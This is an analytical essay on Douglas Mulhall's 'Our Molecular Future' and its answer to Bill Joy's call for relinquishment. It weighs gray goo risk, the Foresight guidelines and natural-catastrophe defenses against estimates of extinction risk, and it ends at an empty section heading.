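# Douglas Mulhall's "Our Molecular Future" (2002) and its answer to Bill Joy

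## Bill Joy's proposal, the Foresight Institute and Douglas Mulhall

*Our Molecular Future* (2002), by Douglas Mulhall, is a book of technology forecasting for general readers. Mulhall, a technology journalist who had worked on water recycling and flood prevention, argued that people should develop molecular machines and artificial intelligence despite the risks, because these technologies could protect them from earthquakes, tsunamis, asteroid impacts and other natural disasters. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for an end to some of the same research. Inventors, philosophers and students of technology responded to the essay, and Mulhall's book was one of these responses. Both sides took much of their vocabulary from a book published in the 1980s.

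### Molecular nanotechnology and gray goo

K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products and machines by placing molecules precisely, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The term does not cover the particles in sunblock or the carbon nanotubes that companies already sell, which are materials rather than machines. According to the Foresight Institute's account of its own history, Drexler, who co-founded the nonprofit in 1986, reasoned that such machines are possible because living cells are full of molecular machines that build complicated things. He thought engineers could start by redesigning proteins, use those proteins to make sturdier machines out of other materials, and after several generations arrive at devices that hold reactive fragments of molecules in position and bond them to a workpiece.

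Drexler called such a device an assembler and thought assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a 1991 book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, uses a more familiar image, an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot arms that is a million times smaller than usual and runs a million times faster.

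An assembler handles only a few atoms at a time, so making anything of visible size would take enormous numbers of them. The obvious way to get that many is self-replication, in which assemblers build more assemblers. If every machine makes one copy of itself per round, one machine becomes 2ⁿ machines after n rounds, or about a thousand after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty. This growth accounts for both the promise and the fear of self-replication. A later definition by the Foresight Institute requires a replicator to contain both the machinery and the instructions for making a device like itself, which excludes a factory that only stamps out identical bolts.

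Drexler himself warned that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones and cover the world in inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem, and the Foresight Institute has also used a more technical name, global ecophagy. Drexler said replicators could easily prove unstoppable if nobody prepared for them. His proposed preparations included sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and assemblers limited to making approved products. Like Drexler, Foresight sought to secure the benefits of these technologies while avoiding careless use, malicious use and unintended consequences.

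Drexler later dropped the swarms of free-standing assemblers in favor of a factory about the size of a microwave oven. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced a technical paper in which he and Chris Phoenix answered the gray goo fear. That paper came out four years after Joy's essay and two years after Mulhall's book. Joy had taken up the fear from Drexler's 1986 book.

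### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was himself a technologist who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but stopped thinking about nanotechnology after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. Two conversations returned him to the subject. In autumn 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for an intelligent robot. He also concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

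Joy's argument begins with the capacity for self-replication that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) share. An engineered microbe breeds, an assembler could copy itself, and an intelligent robot could build more robots. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar nuisance that can at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. In the physical world, the same runaway copying could do physical damage. He associated genetics with an engineered plague, nanotechnology with gray goo, and robotics with a robot species that displaces humanity.

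Joy argued that GNR technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction that only states had been capable of. For a long time, building a nuclear weapon required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large-scale operations. GNR technologies would require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought commerce increased the danger, because companies were developing these technologies for profit in the open market, whereas government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century. For the overall risk, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving.

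Joy then considered ways to escape the danger. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. He gave a little more attention to defensive shields, comparing them to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. He recalled Arthur C. Clarke's judgment that local defenses might let only a few percent of missiles through but that a national umbrella was nonsense. The comparison has some force, since a replicator that got past a defense could multiply again. Drexler had proposed an active shield against replicators that would work as a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the living world, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. In a single short paragraph, he extended the objection to genetics and robotics, asserting that shields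 could not be developed in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. This is the least developed step of the essay, but Joy's conclusion depends heavily on it, because relinquishment is "the only realistic alternative" only if defense fails.

Relinquishment meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, on the reasoning that they take great effort to invent but are easy to copy afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would need a similar verification system on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Joy admitted that this would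 be hard, because verification is easier when forbidden work looks different from permitted work, and GNR research does not divide neatly into military and commercial parts. Companies would have to open up proprietary information, people would lose some privacy, and scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

Joy never listed the technologies he wanted people to give up. His essay refers only to "certain GNR technologies", so a reader can take the proposal as a ban on whole fields or on a few kinds of machine. Much of the argument that followed was about which he meant, or should have meant.

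### Three other replies

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought the machines impossible. In Kurzweil's *Promise + Peril* (2000), the disagreement is over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a field to give up. He argued that abandoning all of nanotechnology would not work, because the field is the outcome of a trend toward miniaturization throughout industry, and a ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. A ban would also deny sick people treatments. He favored giving up a narrow class of dangerous designs and adding regulation, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance. His evidence that defenses can keep pace was the computer virus, which had done far less harm than people had feared. That is a weak precedent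 for machines that could kill, as he partly conceded, though he thought a deadlier threat would also provoke a much stronger response.

The philosopher Max More was less conciliatory. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm the people who obeyed it. Even a ban that worked would be morally wrong in his view, because billions of people suffer from diseases and disabilities that these technologies might cure. He wanted open societies to speed up the research and put more work into defenses. The Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes Glenn Reynolds, a member of the institute's board,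 who argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage while a technology is young and lose it as the technology matures, so slowing constructive work could lengthen the period of vulnerability.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid doubted the forecast itself. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) criticized Joy for ignoring the governments, courts, markets and protesters that change a technology's course. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised household power from uranium. They also cited genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers and regulators turned on it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it should not have been. On replication, they argued that any organism or machine needs a hospitable environment to copy itself,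 and that people can organize to change that environment, as they did with sanitation and disease reporting. This argument holds up well for early, fragile replicators. It is weaker for Drexler's omnivorous "bacteria", because the whole living world would be hospitable to them. On that threat, Brown and Duguid relied on the judgment that engineers were a long way from building anything so robust.

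Kurzweil and More objected to relinquishment mainly because it would lead to more illness and less progress. None of these replies relied on the danger of natural catastrophes such as earthquakes and asteroid impacts, which Mulhall later added to the case against relinquishment.

### What the Foresight guidelines ask developers to give up

Kurzweil's chief example of narrow relinquishment was a set of guidelines from Foresight. The institute and a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Foresight invited Joy to discuss the draft in May 2000, and he suggested, among other things, requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute released the first public version that June. Its announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*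 (2000), put the full development of nanotechnology decades away and quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who wanted vigorous research in democracies partly to forestall secret work by undemocratic regimes.

The Foresight Institute's guidelines of 2000 state that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." This is their only flat prohibition on replicator design, and most of the rest is advice. The guidelines discourage evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories. They recommend that devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not available in nature, depend on instructions broadcast from outside, or carry a built-in termination date. Kurzweil had also mentioned a ban on replicators that contain their own codes for replication. The guidelines are less strict, permitting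 a machine to carry its own blueprint if the blueprint is encrypted so that any copying error scrambles it and the faulty copy cannot reproduce.

Developers would therefore give up machines that can multiply in the wild but continue research in the field, whereas Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself. The participants also declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99 percent effective would hand the technology to the remaining 0.01 percent. However, people who would evade a treaty would hardly obey a voluntary code. The Foresight Institute offered partial remedies, which were legal liability for misuse, restricted access to the development tools, insurance discounts for organizations that comply, and commercial disadvantages for those that refuse. These measures affect companies more than they affect the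 small malicious groups that worried Joy.

The Foresight Institute guidelines later changed in two relevant ways. Version 4, from 2004, states that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines and that developers should avoid them except in approved and controlled circumstances. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, listed a rapid response to tsunamis, hurricanes, earthquakes and volcanoes among the benefits that nobody should relinquish lightly. The 2000 text had mentioned only economic and environmental problems that the technology might help solve. Mulhall had written about natural disasters four years before they appeared in the 2006 draft, though nothing shows that Foresight took the idea from him.

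### Mulhall and his tie to Foresight

Mulhall came to the dispute from environmental work. According to the publisher's note, he specialized in sustainable development and had managed scientific institutes that pioneered water recycling and flood prevention with governments, research laboratories and multinational companies. He had also written for newspapers and for magazines such as *The Futurist*. Publishers Weekly's review of *Our Molecular Future* adds that he headed an environmental software consultancy. Two promotional profiles give further details. AbeBooks' *Douglas Mulhall* reports that he co-founded the Ukrainian television network ICTV and was its first chief executive, and Live Forever Club's *Douglas Mulhall* credits him with co-founding South America's first nongovernmental organization for recycling wastewater. Someone who has worked on floods has practical reasons to see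 nature as a source of danger, which may be why his answer to Joy differs so much from Kurzweil's or More's.

Mulhall's link to the Foresight Institute was looser than his title of "Senior Associate" suggests. The institute used the title for members who had made a five-year commitment to support it, rather than for staff. These members received invitations to private gatherings and discounts on conferences. Foresight later renamed them Participating Members, and its *Vision Weekend* lists artists, lawyers, ministers, full-time parents and a viscount among them. Foresight's news item *Coping with our extreme environment* gives Mulhall the title while announcing his article in *The Futurist* on surviving mega-disasters. The article groups genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology as GRAIN, which is close to Joy's GNR with artificial intelligence as a separate item.

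The news item is undated, so it does not show whether Mulhall already held the title when he wrote the book. Either way, he was a supporter, not an employee. Prometheus Books published *Our Molecular Future*, and the publisher's note mentions no role at Foresight. The institute's own views in 2002 were in its guidelines, and the argument for molecular machines as a defense against nature was Mulhall's own.

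## Mulhall's case for using nanotechnology and AI against natural catastrophes

Mulhall weighed the danger of new technologies against the danger of facing the next large eruption or asteroid without them. In a later article in *The Futurist*, quoted by the American radio program Coast to Coast AM, he wrote that the reason for going ahead with such risky technologies may be "to win the race against nature's next onslaught".

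The book has 392 pages and 23 chapters in three parts. Bezold (2002), in *Publications*, reprinted an abstract that outlines all three. Part 1 surveys the four GRAIN technologies, which Mulhall expected to merge. Part 2, "Nature's Time Bombs", describes natural disasters, and Part 3 proposes a "molecular defense" against them. In his 2004 review, Mitchell Howe counted ten chapters on natural catastrophes. Mulhall considers both technology and disasters on page 251, where he asks what will happen to land prices when owners can build palatial homes cheaply, and to real estate if a tsunami covers the coastline.

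Part 2 also includes human-made disasters, such as nuclear war, an engineered virus and rogue replicators that eat the biosphere. Mulhall therefore accepted that the gray goo Joy feared was possible.

### The argument step by step

The reviews, the publisher's description and Mulhall's articles agree on the outline of the argument:

1. Natural extremes recur more often than people assume.
2. Present means cannot stop the worst of them.
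3. GRAIN technologies could stop them, or at least let people come through them.
4. Giving up those technologies would therefore leave people exposed.

The first premise, according to the publisher's description on Simon & Schuster's website, is that climate changes, earthquakes and asteroid collisions may be parts of a natural cycle, recurring "more often than we've thought possible". Neither the description nor the reviews give a rate for any of these events, and the argument needs one. An eruption that happens on average once in 100,000 years has about a 0.05 percent chance of happening in the next 50 years, which leaves time to develop the technology slowly or to wait. For one that happens on average every 200 years, the chance is about 22 percent. Mulhall seems to have noticed this gap, because he recommends in Part 3 building a more accurate picture of nature's past catastrophes.

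Mulhall's disasters also vary greatly in size. Part 2 opens with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ranking of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom included all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union because its consequences might have been "global and terminal". Most of Mulhall's disasters are less severe. *A natureza ditará o futuro*, from the Brazilian environmental news site ((o))eco, quotes at length from an article Mulhall wrote on surviving mega-disasters. In that article, he distinguished planet-destroying asteroids and human-made catastrophes from eruptions, chains of earthquakes, unexplained floods, solar or polar changes and repeated meteor showers. He thought people could survive any of the events in the second group, though they might lose infrastructure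 and harvests and have to live with contamination from industrial debris. He added that nature's periodic upheavals could return humanity to a primitive way of life. Even so, the claim about frequency is most plausible for disasters that ruin a region or a food supply, and few of those could end the species.

On the second premise, *The Futurist* article concedes that people cannot yet fully describe, detect or defend themselves against severe natural events. *New technologies vs. mega-disasters*, a brief report of what Mulhall told the World Future Society, says more bluntly that "we're not ready." Yet after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, Mulhall called for an immediate global warning system, a defense that needed no new technology. According to ((o))eco, he pointed out that the international group coordinating the Pacific warnings had worked out in 2003 how to extend them to other oceans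 and lacked only a small amount of money. The tsunami warning center in Hawaii estimated that a global system would cost $10 million to $20 million. A warning lets people leave but does not protect ports or houses, so for tsunamis the second premise holds better for property than for lives.

The third premise has a stronger and a weaker version. According to the Publishers Weekly summary, Mulhall held that the technology was the only way to combat these threats. His own statement to the World Future Society was more cautious: "we might be gaining the tools to adapt to massive natural changes." The case against a ban needs something close to the stronger version, because if sea walls, food stores and warning systems would provide most of the protection, people could give up assemblers and lose little of it.

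The fourth step is in substance an answer to Joy, since a ban on molecular machines would also rule out defenses built from them. It is less clear whether Mulhall argued with him by name, because the publisher's description, the abstract and the reviews by Howe and Publishers Weekly all present the argument without mentioning Joy. The opponents in the *The Futurist* article are environmentalists. Mulhall acknowledged that deliberately altering the ecology would pose a terrible dilemma for them, because protecting their own species would mean dropping their resistance to technologies such as genetic engineering. He had spent his career among environmentalists, so in Part 3 he asks them to redefine "sustainable development" to include defenses against known natural risks.

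Part 3 also sets out principles for developing risky technologies. One is to favor scientific freedom over intellectual property restrictions, whereas Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of some knowledge. Others are to question claims of "national security", redesign democracy for artificial intelligence and undertake large, inspiring projects. Mulhall conceded that a "cultural tsunami" from molecular advances would probably arrive before any natural cataclysm. This timing suits his argument because a defense has to exist before the disaster does, but it also means that people would have to live through the dangers of the technology first.

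### Fabricators, thinking robots and "Robo sapiens"

Part 1 surveys the technologies these defenses would use. They include the desktop fabricator, a household machine similar to an inkjet printer that could make any three-dimensional object. Mulhall expected every home to have one at almost no cost. Bezold's abstract adds nearer-term prospects, such as cures for malaria and dengue fever, instant translation, and clothing that changes color on a spoken command and gives its wearer artificial muscle power.

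Mulhall predicts two kinds of robots. "Robo servers" would be highly intelligent in narrow areas, and companies would build billions of them. "Robo sapiens" would have human-level intelligence. According to Publishers Weekly, Mulhall reasons that nanotechnology would increase computing power so much that people could soon build robots capable of independent thought, emotional response and reproduction. People would then share the world with a new species and have to decide on "robot rights". Peter Menzel and Faith D'Aluisio also used the name "Robo sapiens" as the title of an MIT Press book, which Drexler praised in a notice on the Foresight Institute's website.

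Humans would change too, becoming what Mulhall called *Homo provectus*, people with prosthetics connected to their nervous systems. A world population of 15 billion would include both kinds of robot. He also wrote that unemployment would soar, robotics companies would become the world's largest corporations, and cheap manufacturing would produce an "overabundance economy" in which overconsumption was a serious problem.

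Mulhall gave rough dates for some of these forecasts in radio interviews. Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002* (2002) summarizes one in which he discussed the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2030. In another, according to Art Bell Archive's *February 26, 2005* (2005), he estimated that assemblers could be working within 15 to 20 years. That period ended in 2025 without a general-purpose assembler, while AI advanced a long way on conventionally made chips. The two technologies have depended on each other less than the idea of a GRAIN merger implied.

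Mulhall also argued that some of his forecasts had come true before the book went on sale. Coast to Coast AM lists his examples as very strong aerogels for building, the malaria genome, the discovery of "nanobacteria" that might cause heart disease, and computers that beat stockbrokers at picking stocks. He called such advances "the kernels of a new molecular economy". The aerogels are a nanoscale material, but none of the examples is an assembler, a molecular machine that builds things, so they are poor evidence that assemblers were close.

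### The five defenses in "Preparing for Armageddon"

Mulhall presents his defenses most concisely in "Preparing for Armageddon", an article in the May–June issue of *The Futurist*. The Foresight Institute's notice of the article gives no year, but ((o))eco dates it to 2001, so it probably appeared about a year before the book. If so, Mulhall was already a Senior Associate of the institute when the book came out. The notice lists five defenses, and his other writing indicates what most of them would involve.

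Rapid-escape vehicles would carry people away from a flood or an eruption. *New technologies vs. mega-disasters* mentions pilotless craft. Nanotechnology would provide the light, strong materials they need, and AI would guide them. A city could then evacuate people without finding thousands of trained pilots.

Mulhall's example of extreme engineering is a network of high-speed tunnels across continents that would double as evacuation corridors. Engineers would need faster ways of tunneling and carbon nanotubes for construction. The project would not require assemblers if manufacturers could make enough nanotubes cheaply. Tunnels that carry passengers every day could earn money during the decades when no disaster comes. The book also describes a grander version, a supersonic tunnel around the world that robots help to build.

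In Mulhall's optimistic scenario, humanity reoccupies the devastated land immediately after a huge disaster and replaces the lost crops before anyone starves. That would take an enormous amount of labor in places that are dangerous for people, and robots intelligent enough to work in rubble could provide it. Genetics might contribute crops that tolerate ash or salt.

Environmentally benign products would reduce the contamination that Mulhall listed among the harms of a survivable disaster. An earthquake or a flood breaks open factories, warehouses and homes and spreads their contents. If those contents were harmless, survivors could return sooner. Making such products requires better chemistry and materials but little use of robots or AI, and it would be worth doing even if no disaster happened.

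The last defense, disaster-proof people, is the most radical and the vaguest. Mulhall wrote that people would need to remake themselves and parts of their ecology to survive in the future. The book's *Homo provectus* and clothing with built-in sensors suggest he had in mind a mixture of genetics, prosthetics and constant medical monitoring. A stronger body might help someone climb out of a collapsed building, but it would be of little use against a tsunami or a year without a harvest.

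None of the five clearly requires a machine that copies itself. They would reduce the damage or speed up the recovery, but not stop the eruption or earthquake. In the July 2002 interview, Mulhall went further and suggested that nanotechnology could prevent an asteroid impact by taking the asteroid apart molecule by molecule. An asteroid one kilometer across weighs more than a billion tons, so this would take a vast number of machines, and the most obvious way to get them there would be to let them copy themselves on the asteroid, using it as raw material.

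### The California eruption

The book describes its most ambitious defense in a story set in the future. A mega-eruption begins in California, with earthquakes, tsunamis and a stifling plume of dust. In Howe's account, self-replicating machines have spread through the Earth's crust, oceans and atmosphere, where they reproduce by the trillions and feed on naturally occurring molecules. They turn the eruption into a "dud".

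Machines in the crust would presumably act on the eruption and the earthquakes, machines in the sea on the tsunamis, and machines in the air on the dust. Howe does not explain the physical steps. Dust is the easiest case to imagine, since small machines could gather fine particles into clumps heavy enough to fall. Weakening an eruption is much harder, because the machines would have to release or redirect the magma's heat and pressure, and that energy must go somewhere. A tsunami raises the same difficulty, since the machines would have to absorb or scatter the energy of a wave that may extend across an ocean.

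The scenario depends on self-replication because it requires so many machines. Art Bell Archive reports that in the 2002 interview Mulhall, following Drexler, counted self-replication among the requirements for molecular nanotechnology. Starting from a single machine, 40 rounds of doubling give about a trillion. If each were a micrometer across, about the size of a bacterium, a trillion packed together would fill one cubic centimeter. A cubic kilometer of machines, which is still small beside an ocean, would take about 90 rounds. "Trillions" of machines that size would therefore be far too few.

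The machines would also have to be in place early, because a swarm that started to multiply only when the ground began to shake might be too late. The scenario therefore works better if replicators already live in the environment and feed on what they find there. The Foresight guidelines prohibit replicators with this ability.

### What AI adds to the defenses

Mulhall presented the four GRAIN technologies as a package, but they have different roles in his argument. Molecular machines and the materials made with them make it possible to build the tunnels and light vehicles, dismantle the asteroid and prevent the eruption. AI guides the vehicles and supplies judgment for the work crews. Howe's account of the eruption story mentions only the replicators. A swarm spread through rock, water and air would surely need some system to coordinate it, and AI is the natural candidate, but that is an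 inference from the scale of the task.

These jobs also need only fairly narrow intelligence. Mulhall's robo servers could steer an evacuation craft or clear a collapsed bridge. No defense on his list needs a robot with emotions, the ability to reproduce or a claim to rights. Coast to Coast AM's *The Future of Nanotechnology* describes another interview, in which he and the host discussed machines as the possible next step in human evolution, an idea with no evident connection to natural disasters. A reader could accept his whole argument from natural disasters and still oppose building Robo sapiens.

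## Whether the case answers Joy

Mulhall's argument succeeds only if the risk that the disputed technologies add is smaller than the natural risk that only they could remove. Cures and cheap goods do not count here, because Kurzweil and others had already argued from such benefits, and Mulhall's contribution was the argument that the technologies could protect people from nature.

Hughes (2007), who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, compared the risks in much the same way in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. He wrote that there are "apocalyptic risks on both sides" and that over several decades renouncing technology might be more dangerous than developing it. He listed earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and asteroid impacts among the hazards new technology could make less harmful.

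Relinquishment deserves credit only for the dangers it would prevent, and Kurzweil and More had argued that a ban would fail. Hughes agreed, because governments had never succeeded in completely banning a technology with valuable peaceful uses. He accepted Mulhall's premise but still wanted international regulation, with inspectors and real sanctions, rather than unrestricted development.

### Natural extinction

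Extinction is the easiest case to quantify. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is a constant r, the chance of surviving for T years is exp(−rT). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about 10 percent if r were 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if r were 1 in 14,000. Since people are still here, the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

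Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this method to derive those two rates in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Both are ceilings, and the true rate could be far lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 10 percent ceiling to 1 in 870,000. Unlike a list of known dangers, the method also covers natural hazards not yet identified.

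Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, had made a simpler calculation for the British government's chief scientific adviser. They reasoned that humans would probably not have lasted 2,000 centuries if the risk of extinction had been above 1 in 500 per century. The same reasoning gave a limit of 1 in 5,000 for *Homo erectus*, which lasted 18,000 centuries. They put the chance of surviving that long at those levels of risk at under 2 percent in both cases. The second figure should be about 2.7 percent, but the error does not affect their conclusion.

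Bostrom had seen a difficulty with this reasoning in 2002, which is that people can ask the question only on a planet where their ancestors survived, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. If the ability arises by chance in a single step, the ceiling rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even if the process is extremely slow. Where extinction is frequent, most species that survive to study their past developed science early, so their record is short. A long record is uninformative only if science takes nearly the full 200,000 years and almost never arrives sooner, which Snyder-Beattie's team considered implausible.

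Over two centuries, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.23 percent. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He set no date for it, but he thought the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries would come from advanced technology. If nanotechnology accounted for a hundredth of his 25 percent, it would roughly match the ceiling on natural extinction, and Mulhall's machines would have to prevent every natural extinction to offset the risk they added. Bostrom's figure is a personal judgment, and there is no survival record for machines that nobody has built. Still, the added risk would have to be very small for the argument to work on extinction alone.

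By the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction during a century without the machines would be at most about 0.1 percent. Over a million years without them, even a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would leave humanity only about one chance in three of surviving. Natural extinction is therefore a good reason not to give up protective technology forever, but it gives us little reason to hurry.

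### Disasters that people survive

Most of Mulhall's disasters fall outside this calculation. An eruption that kills a hundred million people does not end the species, so a 200,000-year record of survival is compatible with many such eruptions. As *Extinction of the human species* notes, an extinction event would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

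The most severe eruption of the past two million years occurred about 74,000 years ago, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. They also report that eruptions ejecting more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material occur once in 1.1 million years by one estimate and once in 17,000 years by another. The higher frequency implies about a 0.6 percent chance of such an eruption per century, roughly five times the ceiling on the chance of extinction.

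Suppose, for illustration, that such an eruption would kill a tenth of a population of eight billion. With one eruption every 17,000 years, that would average about 47,000 deaths a year. A technology that prevented all of these deaths would cause about as many expected deaths as it prevented if it also carried a 0.06 percent chance per century of killing everyone. People who also give weight to future generations, as Bostrom did, would tolerate even less risk.

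Mulhall has a better case if civilization is at stake, as he feared. Bostrom counted a permanent collapse as an existential disaster too, since survivors might find that their ancestors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. Hunter-gatherers had no such civilization to lose, so most of the 200,000 years provide no evidence about this risk. Farming societies go back only about 10,000 years. Applied to that record, the 10 percent test gives a much higher upper limit of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3 percent a century. The actual risk could be lower, and Bostrom thought this kind of collapse much less likely than sudden extinction. But the survival record is weaker evidence against Mulhall on collapse than on extinction, where it nearly settles the matter.

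### Howe's two objections

In his 2004 review, Howe complained that Mulhall opened his chapters on natural disasters with Bostrom's ranking and seemed not to notice that it undercut them. The ranking placed natural calamities at the bottom and omitted earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis, yet these took up much of the next 90 pages. The misuse of nanotechnology, which was ranked first, got hardly any space. Howe added that the natural danger was growing imperceptibly slowly while the technological danger was accelerating.

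Howe was nearly right about the ranking. Bostrom's paper listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth could suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, accidental gray goo sixth, natural disease ninth, an asteroid or comet impact tenth, and runaway global warming from greenhouse gases last. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes because they seemed too unlikely to end the species. Mulhall may have known the paper through the Foresight Institute, since Bostrom had presented an early version at its gathering for Senior Associates in April 2001. Bostrom thanked Joy for discussing the paper with him.

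Mulhall's best reply is that the list ranks causes of extinction, and a disaster can be well worth preventing without being on it. Bostrom also offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm finding. This reply defends the subject of Mulhall's book, but it does not show that the technology is worth its risk. Bostrom's policy advice only partly supports Mulhall. Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a watertight ban on a profitable technology, and he proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. By protective he mainly meant defenses against other technologies, such as vaccines against engineered germs. He expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to build than a defense against it, which is close to Joy's view of shields.

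The second objection concerns the self-replicating machines in the California eruption story. Howe accepted that engineers might keep such machines from mutating into gray goo, and that if anything could justify using them, this emergency would. But he worried that in a society where replicators are commonplace, many people would have the opportunity to introduce a flaw, through carelessness or malice, that turns one into "a fatal cancer of the biosphere."

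Making replicators depend on broadcast instructions, as the Foresight guidelines recommended, would prevent many careless mistakes, but a malicious builder would leave the safeguard out. Mulhall's answer would then depend on someone detecting and destroying the rogue machines in time.

### Policing the replicators

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) partly in response to the discussion Joy had started. The paper calculates how quickly self-replicating machines could consume all living things. Its simplest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would be enough to build about 1.2 trillion tonnes of replicators. Starting from one machine, unchecked growth would reach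 that total in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Dispersal and heat would both slow the machines down. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the globe, although a million evenly spaced release points would cut this to 40 minutes. Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, so fast growth would boil or burn the living matter the machines feed on. They would need about 20 months to keep the warming to about 4°C, near the level he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster machines would run hotter, and satellites with infrared sensors could spot them sooner.

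These figures support Mulhall's case if the machines are as wasteful as Freitas assumed. Drexler had suggested that the heat released might in theory be a thousand times smaller. In that case the final doubling, which would consume half the living world, could take only about 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

Airborne machines would give much less warning. Freitas described "gray dust" that builds itself from air and sunlight until it blocks out the sun. About three and a half hours would pass between the first detection, at 1 percent dimming, and complete darkness. His cleanup fleet of non-replicating machines would drag fine nets through the atmosphere, taking about 24 hours per sweep. The defenders could still catch up, because the dust would stop growing exponentially once the machines shaded one another, and better dust monitors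 might detect it earlier. But the defenders would need nets ready in advance at about a million sites.

A patient attacker would be harder to stop, because the machines could multiply quietly and begin to destroy only after they had stopped copying themselves. To illustrate the surveillance needed, Freitas imagined monitoring machines that visit every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. This would take about 10²¹ machines, drawing some 10 gigawatts. Policing might therefore suffice in a world that already had mature nanotechnology and had used it for defense first, but it would help little in the earlier years that worried Joy.

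Mulhall's eruption machines would make the policing harder. They seem to need to replicate in nature, which the Foresight guidelines forbid, and those in the air and sea would resemble the gray dust and seabed "gray plankton" that Freitas treated as threats. As long as all such machines are illegal, the police can treat any trace of one as a threat. Once trillions of them are legal, the police have to tell good ones from bad ones, and a saboteur can start with a machine that is already everywhere. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves. His moratorium is much narrower than Joy's relinquishment, but it would rule out the California scenario.

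Freitas's nets suggest a better answer to Howe. Factories could build defensive machines in advance, and these would not need to copy themselves. Howe's objection would then be much weaker, but only because Mulhall would have given up the scenario that prompted it.

### Defenses that do not need assemblers

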